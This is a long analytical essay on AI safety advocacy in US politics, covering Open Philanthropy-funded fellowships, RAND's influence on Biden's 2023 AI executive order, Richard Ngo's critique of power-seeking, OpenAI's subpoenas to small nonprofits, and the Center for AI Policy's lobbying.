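Politico published its investigation in October 2023, while the Senate was holding its first large meetings on AI. It found Horizon fellows working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system for AI companies. Current or former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

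The investigation also found close ties between the funder and the companies that Congress might regulate. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Matheny was a trustee of the trust that oversees the company.

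It was much less clear what the fellows had done with their positions. Politico wrote in its headline that the network "took over Washington", but it identified no bill provision written by a Horizon fellow. Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

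Several critics thought the network served the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to meet its conditions. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". It is therefore hard to see licensing as a favour to Anthropic, the company Open Philanthropy was closest to in 2023.

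The complaint about disclosure is stronger because it would hold even if no fellow had ever changed a bill. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the public should know where such fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy advisers through a foundation that looked independent. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted to bar fellows from working on any issue in which their funder had a policy interest. Levine and Zwetsloot answered that other organisations paid for congressional fellows too, and that Horizon was now independent. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

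Within days, Lazzaro (2023) repeated the charge in stronger terms, telling readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But Horizon had named its fellows and their offices on its website, which was one of Politico's sources. "Covertly" fits Alstott's licensing proposal better, since he had asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the document was not yet final.

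### The Biden order as a return on the investment

On 30 October 2023, two and a half weeks after Politico's article, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the Commerce Department set a different threshold. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for AI safety. It did not include Alstott's licensing plan, so companies did not need permission to train or release models.

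RAND made the best-documented outside contribution. The Washington Examiner later reported that Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". In December Politico reported that Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4. RAND's spokesman said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has denied that Matheny himself helped write the order.

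Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in a September 2024 letter to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony, given only six weeks before Biden signed it. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative website, had told Politico that RAND was running an "influence operation" because it had proposed key provisions itself instead of helping officials with their own ideas. The six matching recommendations suggest that RAND's advice mattered, but they don't show that the White House would otherwise have left those provisions out. Seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test models before release, so officials were already considering similar measures before Alstott testified.

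While Matheny was working in the White House, he recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on cybersecurity and AI, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, according to papers described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on selling advanced chips to China. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner granted that his ties to CSET did not mean that CSET's donors had dictated his views.

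By the time Biden signed the order, Open Philanthropy had put about $120 million into CSET, RAND and the first group of Horizon fellows. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than fifteen months old. The grants also paid for years of research and for people who worked on other policies, including the chip limits, so only part of the $120 million should be counted as the cost of the order. Counting all of it would put the cost at about $8 million for each month the order was in force. Even so, the revocation shows that an expensive success may not last long if it depends on one president.

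In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent measures. Cruz quoted this passage in his letter. But such measures would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, which RAND could not supply. Campos and Schiff describe the movement against extreme AI risks as an elite-led project, closer to the nuclear safety community than to a mass movement. Such a movement can help write an order without having organised any voters who would object when a president cancels it.

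Some of the work outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but changed its emphasis and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies could also still use NIST's published guidance, but the duty to report test results ended.

### Whether the order cost Republican support

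Green-Lowe objected to working through Biden instead of finding sponsors from both parties, and his objection did not depend on what Trump later undid. He argued that if legislators refuse to act, advocates have to accept the refusal, because going around Congress "will quickly and predictably backfire". He thought advocates had made the laws they needed harder to pass in exchange for a measure that would reduce the risk only slightly.

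The reader who credited the order with widening the Overton window also argued that reporting changes behaviour by itself, because a company that must tell the government about alarming test results has a strong reason to fix the problem first, even if no rule forbids releasing the model. The reader also thought the order had drawn attention to safety testing inside the companies. Many advocates had expected Congress to do nothing for years, so the president seemed the only person worth asking. The same reader was fairly optimistic about preparing legislation and waiting for a crisis, "as long as there's time".

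It is hard to say how much the order did to make testing normal. The largest companies had promised tests three months before it and have kept publishing them since it was revoked. The order may have helped establish the habit, but the companies might have continued without it.

Green-Lowe and his readers disagreed less about lasting damage. One reader thought Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden had supported, and noted that some had just backed protection for AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe mostly agreed. Cruz's letter to RAND gives their view some support. He spent much of it accusing the Biden administration of censoring social media, and he treated AI safety standards as the next step in that campaign. He did not argue that AI was harmless. Republicans who objected mainly to Biden could accept similar safety measures from someone else.

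But Cruz also attacked the network. He listed Matheny's connections to Anthropic and Horizon, and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. He demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government on it. In this case, using influence provoked a backlash, much of it directed at the organisations that had supplied the advice. An advocacy group that had openly lobbied for the same provisions would also have made enemies, but those enemies would have had less to expose.

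Republican offices still took Horizon's fellows. The Washington Examiner reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. The Senate included the bill in its annual defence legislation, but Congress left it out of the final version. These placements suggest that the order did not turn Republicans against outside experts in general, and that fellows spread across both parties lose less influence after an election than one president's advisers do.

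### The programmes in 2026

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly since the controversy. It placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and the start of 2026, when it was preparing 35 more, its largest group so far. Its other training and career programmes have helped many more people. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed* quotes Horizon's total of over 150 people who had moved into technology policy by the end of 2025. TechCongress, an older fellowship for technologists, placed 15 people in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its announcement *Where They're Serving*.

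Horizon now gets money from more sources, but it is uncertain how many separate donors that represents. Tax filings for 2022 to 2024 show $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders, according to Grantable. Good Ventures gave 39 percent of that. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many rich donors, so the filings do not show how much Horizon still depends on people who share Open Philanthropy's views.

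CSET may find it harder to replace its first funder, Open Philanthropy. When CSET received its large 2021 grant, it expected the money to last through 2025. Its three Open Philanthropy grants average about $14.6 million a year over the seven years ending in 2025. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of October 2024 gave CSET $275,000 for a year, about 2 percent of that average. RAND, which has many other clients, received another $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025.

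To answer the charge that he stood to profit, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. But the questions about Buchanan's appointment came up again in April 2026, more than a year after Biden left office, when the Washington Examiner published its account of the hiring papers.

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped government would eventually hire enough experts to make fellowships like Horizon's unnecessary. In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting a 2027 group that would join more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The programme now takes senior candidates as well as beginners. The terms posted by Rutgers University list salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

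## The charge that AI safety groups seek power

Horizon takes no position on any law, but critics still accused it of helping a billionaire buy influence. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, offered a general explanation for such reactions. He argued that AI safety groups tend to take actions that significantly increase their power, which he called structural power-seeking, and that people resist such actions whatever the motive. If he is right, groups that build influence for later will provoke some opposition before they have asked for anything.

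### Why good intentions do not help

Ngo used the term power-seeking for activities such as raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and trying to control which values AI systems learn. He also included keeping research secret, recruiting high school and college students, and favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants. Every advocacy group does some of this. Ngo thought AI safety groups did more of it than most, but he did not accuse anyone of being selfish. These groups judge plans by their results, and power is an obvious way to get them. Many feel a heavy responsibility because they expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also concentrate on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and the risks are abstract.

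Outsiders can't easily check why an AI safety group collects money and contacts, because a group that only wanted power would do much the same things and could give the same reasons. So people often ignore the stated reasons and look at who would gain power. Ngo considered this habit useful because so many arguments are convenient for the people making them, but he also blamed it for some of the hostility that AI safety had met. Critics had attacked billionaire philanthropy and the decision to keep some models private, and journalists had written about AI safety as a conspiracy. An accelerationist movement, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible, had formed around open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify).

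Ngo expected the stakes to rise. People who took advanced AI seriously in 2024 could invest money, time and contacts, and gain far more power if AI became much more important. But its importance would also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles. In the earlier calculation, g might be very large while e fell, so a group could gain a great deal of influence and still achieve less than before.

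Ngo suggested two ways to reduce the danger. Safety groups could work on legitimacy, by informing the public or by designing institutions that stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. They could also care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether those officials are competent, since competent people will probably respond sensibly as the risks become clearer. He later added a third suggestion, which he thought might matter most in practice. He wanted people who believe it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome to aim instead for contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated. People who try to ensure an outcome will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and their attempts provoke resistance, which worries them and makes them seek more control.

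Will Aldred, commenting on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, proposed that safety groups should also get better at power struggles. He admitted this was uncooperative but thought it worth doing to some degree. This approach may suit a large foundation better than a group of ten people facing some of the world's richest companies.

### Is everyone seeking power?

Several readers thought Ngo's term was too broad. One gave the example of Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to find a job in housing policy, and said most people would find it ridiculous to call this power-seeking. Ngo answered that such acts add up, as grains of sand eventually make a heap. One event is insignificant, but people notice someone who takes every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find. He conceded that a skilful individual can often gain influence without provoking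 anyone, but thought a whole movement would find this much harder.

Ngo's comparison with other movements rested on impressions. One reader asked if he was sure that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, sought less power than AI safety groups, given that some environmentalists want to reorganise all of society. Ngo pointed out that he had written "most other advocacy groups", and he thought the reader was demanding more proof from him than from anyone else. He also added rapid growth to his list of what sets AI safety apart. Another reader wanted a rigorous comparison with the climate movement, which would still be useful.

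The climate movement also suggests a simpler cause of backlash. One commenter observed that environmentalists want polluters to pay for the damage they do, and people dislike new costs. AI companies would have the same reason to fight a bill requiring audits, even if its sponsors had little power.

The sharpest exchange was about Ngo's job at OpenAI. One reader said that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring more power than any company had ever had. Ngo added a note saying where he worked and that OpenAI had not reviewed the post. He had also written that AI companies seek power, but that the public already expects this of them. OpenAI would benefit if safety groups became less ambitious. That is a good reason to be careful with his advice, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about how outsiders react.

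Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected to grouping all these organisations together. He thought Lightcone sought little power, and he wanted to reduce the influence of much of the rest of the movement. Ngo replied that an Episcopalian could also insist he had nothing to do with the Baptists, but his Muslim or atheist neighbours would see two kinds of Christian. A small group may therefore have to answer for power that others have gathered. Senator Cruz drew a similar link in his letter to RAND.

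Ngo's replies also made his theory harder to test. He said most proposals for AI safety regulation were themselves structurally power-seeking, because they would let safety advocates decide which models companies could release. He put MIRI's open campaigning in the same category. One of his main examples of backlash looks more like a reaction to campaigning than to quiet preparation. He thought safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI had done much to turn the accelerationists from anonymous Twitter users into an organised political force, and he had met libertarians whom California's SB 1047 had pushed in the same direction. A commenter replied that the accelerationists would have organised against any serious proposal to slow AI down.

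If collecting contacts and asking for a law both count as power-seeking, then resistance to either one supports the theory. The theory therefore doesn't help the ten-person group decide whether to collect more contacts this year or ask for its audit bill.

### Polarisation and the 2025 essay

A later reader of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted its facts but rated it at zero, because cooperation would not prevent the biggest problem, partisan division. Because American voters have sorted themselves socially as well as politically, the reader expected any issue that became prominent to divide the parties, however politely advocates behaved, unless the country changed its voting system. Advocates need public attention to get a law passed, but on this view that attention makes them lose support from one party.

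Horizon's placements in Republican offices are compatible with this view, since those fellows work quietly. The view gives groups a reason to find sponsors in both parties before AI becomes a major election issue. But legislators have less reason to act on a subject their voters are not thinking about, so sympathetic early sponsors may not be willing to do much.

Ngo went further into politics in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the transcript of a talk at an effective altruism conference. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety groups get staff and money from it. Ngo divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three periods: developing ideas, up to about 2013; founding organisations; and affecting national politics. A failed start-up only goes bankrupt, but a movement that helps write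 regulation can do enormous harm. He thought safety advocates now had to make sure their influence was good as well as large.

He cited environmentalism as a warning, claiming that environmentalists had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power and obstructing clean energy construction. He could imagine safety advocates doing something similar, perhaps through badly written rules that kept companies from using new safety techniques, or by concentrating control over AI in a few hands. He thought preventing this required people of good character, because politics has few clear rules to show them when they have gone too far. He also wanted advocates to study how societies change over decades and to write up their movement's past mistakes.

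Ngo told his audience to take his claims at about 80 percent of their stated strength, and later conceded that saying environmentalists had caused climate change was an overstatement. A LessWrong reader, Raemon, objected that "be virtuous" does not tell people what to do. The criticism is fair, since an honest and thoughtful director could still choose either a power-first or an advocacy-first strategy. But the essay weakens Flynn's case for taking influential posts before settling on policies. Ngo's examples suggest that a movement can be quite wrong about policy while it is gaining influence, and that outsiders cannot easily correct it afterwards.

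### What gathering power does to a movement

A movement that depends on one large donor also depends on that donor's politics and reputation. In undated forum comments, Ngo wrote that any shortage of money in AI safety was mostly because its biggest funder was "ideologically and politically constrained" and because people did not trust each other enough to distribute the rest of the money. Lightcone is an example. By one participant's account, Good Ventures stopped Open Philanthropy from recommending grants to organisations that build the "rationalist" community around LessWrong, even for their other projects. The same person understood that Moskovitz did not believe in the work and that he thought funding it harmed his reputation. Donors are entitled to make such choices, but when one donor is so much larger than the others, every other group also learns which associations could lose it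 funding.

More donors would help only if they supported a wider range of groups. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, warns that a rush of new money could make opponents more determined if it flows "too narrowly and visibly". He counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington and thinks most share the same tactical ideas, so they could all make the same mistake at once.

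Hiring can narrow a movement in the same way. Ngo complained that effective altruists constantly choose allies by whether they are "value-aligned", meaning that they share the movement's principles. He thought Sam Bankman-Fried might have passed that test very well. Bankman-Fried seemed to agree with the philosophy, but he lacked the ordinary honesty that it took for granted. Ngo also feared that effective altruism would end up mainly supplying recruits to Anthropic, a company that safety advocates may need to regulate.

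Groups have a reasonable case for hiring people who share their concerns. Lukas Gloor argued in the comments on Ngo's 2024 post that someone who still does not take AI risk seriously probably lacks an important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but thought people who do take it seriously usually lack a different kind. Those who are good at following abstract arguments are often poor at making quick decisions in confusing situations, which is much of what a government job involves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further and suggests that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants.

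Guarded speech can start as a sensible choice for one meeting. A lobbyist who thinks AI could kill everyone talks to a senator about Chinese competition because the senator cares about it. If that works, the lobbyist does it again, and the organisation hires people who are good at it. After a few years, its staff may have no practice in explaining their main worry, and the senators it knows may never have heard it. Ngo warned that a movement needs politically skilled recruits but that they can weaken its habit of seeking the truth. He later lost interest in softening messages to attract more people, because he thought those who need a softer message can seldom think clearly about AI. That reasoning applies to recruiting researchers, but a bill needs votes from people who will never study AI closely. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI similarly complains that safety advocates avoid speaking plainly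 to politicians.

An organisation can also forget what it wanted the influence for. A group that follows the rule of waiting whenever W is above 1 could wait indefinitely, because it can repeat the calculation each year and get the same answer. Meanwhile, its staff have jobs and friendships they might lose in a fight. Habryka said he had spent about 40 percent of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism, and concluded that its leaders cared mainly about short-term power and protecting themselves. He is hardly neutral, given his dispute with Open Philanthropy, but he knew many of these people well.

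One of Ngo's critics, who believed that some power-seeking was necessary, offered the partial answer that anyone gaining power should accept limits on its future use at the same time. He distrusted people who could not yet say how they would use power but asked others to trust that they would know when the time came. That is close to the power-first strategy as Flynn presented it in 2017. A group could reduce the problem by deciding in advance what it would ask for and what event would prompt the request, and by telling its donors both.

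### Sacks and Anthropic

Two disputes in the second half of 2025 offer a rough test of Ngo's prediction about backlash. On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that a company gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it, often so that smaller rivals can't afford to comply. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 about two weeks earlier.

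The immediate cause was "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks was responding directly to Clark's post about the essay, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also rejected the charge and stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, describes a wider split among technology investors over the dispute.

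Sacks reacted much as Ngo would have predicted. He treated Clark's stated fear as a cover for commercial interest, and Clark could not have settled the question by explaining his motives. But Clark had written openly for the public, which Ngo had expected to look less like power-seeking. Anthropic is a poor test of Ngo's advice to inform the public, because it is a rich company that sells products and has good reasons to want influence over the rules. A nonprofit that published the same essay might have drawn less suspicion, or perhaps only less attention.

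### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's critics were much smaller. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit founded by a 15-year-old in 2020, had three full-time employees. It had helped to pass SB 53 and had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional business. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI demanded all his private communications about SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to speak publicly about the subpoena, because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

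Tyler Johnston was the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man came to his home with legal documents from OpenAI on the evening of 19 August. Johnston said that if OpenAI had only asked whether Elon Musk was funding him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he said, it had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public that his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

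OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its lawsuit with Musk, who had challenged the restructuring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief in support of some of Musk's arguments. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and he wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on how it should fit with other standards, as The Decoder reported. Calvin disagreed, because OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted the largest developers from the law's main requirements.

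Kwon had a reasonable point about the brief. A company in a lawsuit may well want to know who funds an organisation that supports the other side, and undisclosed donors became an issue again in the 2026 election campaigns. But he could have learned who funded Encode without Calvin's messages about a state bill. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a news report that OpenAI had also asked about Musk's involvement in founding Encode and its contacts with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin said no such documents existed. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from pursuing further evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta played in it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that these questions would have to wait. Encode refused to hand anything over, and in October Calvin said that OpenAI had not replied.

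OpenAI continued to suspect a hidden sponsor. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to find out who funded its critics and whether those backers owned shares in competitors. A campaigner quoted in the same Decoder article thought the company had trouble believing that people could simply care about the issue. Here again, as Ngo described, a company judged its critics by who would benefit if they won.

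### Who drew the backlash

OpenAI went after Encode and the Midas Project when they criticised its restructuring and, in Encode's case, lobbied for a law. Both groups were small, worked in the open and had little accumulated influence, so staying small and open may not protect a group in the way Ngo's argument might suggest. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for laws that states were already considering or passing. In both disputes, the resistance followed public action, and the accusers claimed that some larger power was behind that action.

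Horizon and RAND, which were quietly gathering influence, had also faced counter-mobilisation, so the record gives little support to the idea that either strategy avoids it. The record does suggest that the two kinds of group suffer differently. Attention focused on Horizon's and RAND's ties to donors and companies, but in Encode's case it focused on OpenAI's own conduct. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, criticised its "dishonesty & intimidation tactics".

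The campaigners also kept going. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the violation, and Calvin publicly disputed its defence, according to Fortune (2026). By May OpenAI had also won its trial against Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). For Encode at least, r seems to have stayed above zero, since Encode came out of the fight with a law it could cite and a much larger audience. Encode may not be typical. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that the subpoenas were among the things unsettling nonprofit and foundation leaders, and a group that decides to keep quiet after seeing another receive one will rarely announce it.

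The ten-person group can answer questions about its donors by publishing their names. A demand to name every congressional office it has spoken to would be harder to deal with, because most of its influence comes from those contacts. Staffers who think their emails may end up in a lawsuit could stop replying, even if a court eventually rejects the demand.

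## The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied at once and ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a real organisation much like the ten-person group in the earlier examples. It had ten employees at its largest, wanted Congress to require audits of the most advanced AI models, and had to keep raising money to survive. It began lobbying for a law soon after its founding in 2023 and closed in 2025 without getting one passed.

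In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy contrasted itself with organisations that were "amassing influence that can be used later". It planned to write bills and lobby for them while the 2023 policy window was open. It also told officials plainly that it was worried about extinction, a concern some other groups in Washington preferred not to mention.

### Two years in Washington

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Much of this team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, had joined to work on legislation but ended up running the organisation while still drafting its bill, hiring its staff and writing its grant applications. CAIP had five or fewer employees for most of its first year and reached ten only in January 2025.

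The Center for AI Policy's budget was then about $1.6 million a year, almost all of it for salaries and health insurance. According to its website, it depended mainly on individual donors, several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It also received seed money through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. It took no money from companies that build AI, but it did not publish its individual donors' names, and this would have made it hard to answer the kind of question OpenAI later put to Encode.

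CAIP's first proposal was for a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and shut down development in an emergency. By April 2024 it had turned its ideas into a complete draft, the Responsible AI Act. A second version, published on 29 April 2025, relied more on private auditors and less on regulators, in the hope of winning Republican support. Under this version:

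- Developers of the most advanced models would have to pay for an outside audit, and a small government office could block a model's release if it found the audit inadequate.
- Developers, makers of add-on software and users could each be liable for the whole of a catastrophe they had caused together. Groups of victims could sue once their losses reached $1 billion.
- Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres would have to check who their customers were.
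- The government could step in immediately if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

CAIP estimated the cost at $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry. It did not ask for a pause in AI development, although Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enforce it. Congressional staff invited CAIP back when it proposed audits, but when it raised the idea of a moratorium, they responded with blank stares and the meeting soon ended.

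Nobody in Congress had published anything as broad. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had released a one-page outline in 2023. Mitt Romney and three colleagues introduced a bill in December 2024, but it dealt only with people using AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

Press statements on the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* page suggest that CAIP was willing to offend people it needed. When a bipartisan group of senators published its plan for AI in May 2024, CAIP called it a "roadmap to nowhere". CAIP also praised Romney's bill, and when Trump chose David Sacks as an adviser, it said it looked forward to working with him.

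### What the meetings achieved

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, most of them in the second year. Green-Lowe said CAIP's lobbyists saw most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Congress has 535 members, and 406 meetings would cover only about 100 offices four times each, so his statement can be true only of the offices most interested in AI.

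The staff they met often knew very little about AI. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical staffer with several subjects to cover could spare 20 to 30 minutes a year for it. In December 2024 at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One member of Congress did not know that people can't understand a language model simply by reading its workings. Filling such gaps requires no new research, which was a large part of Green-Lowe's argument for sending more people to Washington.

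Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to bills they were drafting. One change would have given a safety office more power, and another would have protected its officials' financial independence. None of these bills passed, though that Congress passed unusually few laws of any kind. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would have broken their trust, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that endorsement at least did not duplicate what other groups were doing.

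Green-Lowe also credited CAIP with improving press coverage of AI safety, which had often portrayed the movement as a billionaires' project. A reader of a former employee's account suggested instead that journalists lost interest in the safety groups once they saw that the industry had far more power, and the employee found this fairly convincing. CAIP's staff admitted they did not really know what effect the organisation had had.

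### Counting researchers and advocates

In May 2025, with about $150,000 left, Green-Lowe began publishing *An Activist View of AI Governance*. After the appeal for donations, he explained how he arrived at his figure of three researchers for every advocate.

He counted 202.5 full-time researchers working on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mostly by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical AI safety, and most researchers based in Britain. He also left out CAIP's ten employees because he expected them to lose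 their jobs. Counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1.

Job titles are a rough guide to what people do. Jeff Alstott of RAND would presumably count as a researcher, yet he and his colleagues gave the White House drafts for Biden's executive order. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional. He still estimated that there were almost three researchers for each advocate. He kept the list of names private because some organisations did not want to be identified with AI safety. He thought their caution was a mistake, since a politician who took such a group for an ordinary national security think tank would have no reason to call it in an AI emergency.

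Green-Lowe wanted more advocates because research changes a company's behaviour only indirectly. A paper comparing types of regulation might help someone improve a proposal, which might help someone else draft a bill, which a lobbyist could then take to Congress. With fewer than 60 lobbyists and campaigners at the end of this chain, he thought most of the research would never reach anyone who could act on it. Two builders don't need the full-time surveyor that a thousand may need. He described a class of "orphaned" policies that researchers had worked out years ago and nobody had taken to Congress.

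Green-Lowe valued the field's work as Q × P, the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. This formula doesn't fully support reversing the ratio of researchers to advocates. If Q rose in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, reversing the present numbers would leave the product unchanged, and an equal split would be best. To justify having more advocates than researchers, he also needs to show that extra research is worth much less than extra advocacy. He has a fair argument for that, because a good paper from 2022 is still available in 2025, whereas a lobbyist has to keep meeting staffers and start again when they leave.

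### Reasons to wait, and his answers

Many funders and researchers doubted that anyone knew which policies would help. Green-Lowe replied that experts disagree about when superintelligence will arrive but know enough about how companies train AI to see that some regulation is better than none. He thought a law that made chief executives get a second opinion was very likely to help, because they get most of the profit from releasing a model early and bear little of the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. He compared the costs with a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion even if each life is valued at only $1 million.

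Even if an audit law did only a hundredth as much good, its estimated benefit would be $10 billion, enough to cover more than nine years of CAIP's estimated costs. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that a law could make things worse. CAIP chose to lobby Congress partly because Congress rarely repeals its laws, but this also means a bad law could last a long time, as Flynn worried in 2017. To limit this danger, CAIP's draft included an office to update the technical thresholds and a right for citizens to challenge the regulator's decisions. A former employee suggested that critics could also ask for an expiry date.

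Green-Lowe did not expect audits to create a monopoly, because a $1 million audit would not drive out a company that had spent $1 billion on computing. He also doubted that companies would move abroad, since they already pay high rents and taxes to stay in places like San Francisco. One reader pointed out that new investment could still go abroad, for instance into data centres, even if no company moved. Green-Lowe accepted that America might lose some influence this way but thought the reduction in risk would be worth it.

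Another objection was that the movement did not yet know how to lobby. Green-Lowe answered that people have to practise politics to learn it, just as a children's doctor can't learn her job by writing journal articles. Advocates have to explain an idea to many staffers, see how they react and try again, and they need allies who already know them when a bill comes up. Beginners who were afraid of doing damage could practise on less controversial bills, or in state and local politics. He thought an average of four hours' training per person would stop most advocates from sounding partisan. He also dismissed the idea of staying quiet until a bill was ready to pass, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 and at least one would notice. Anton Leicht's argument that early bills create opposition depends largely on what happened in California.

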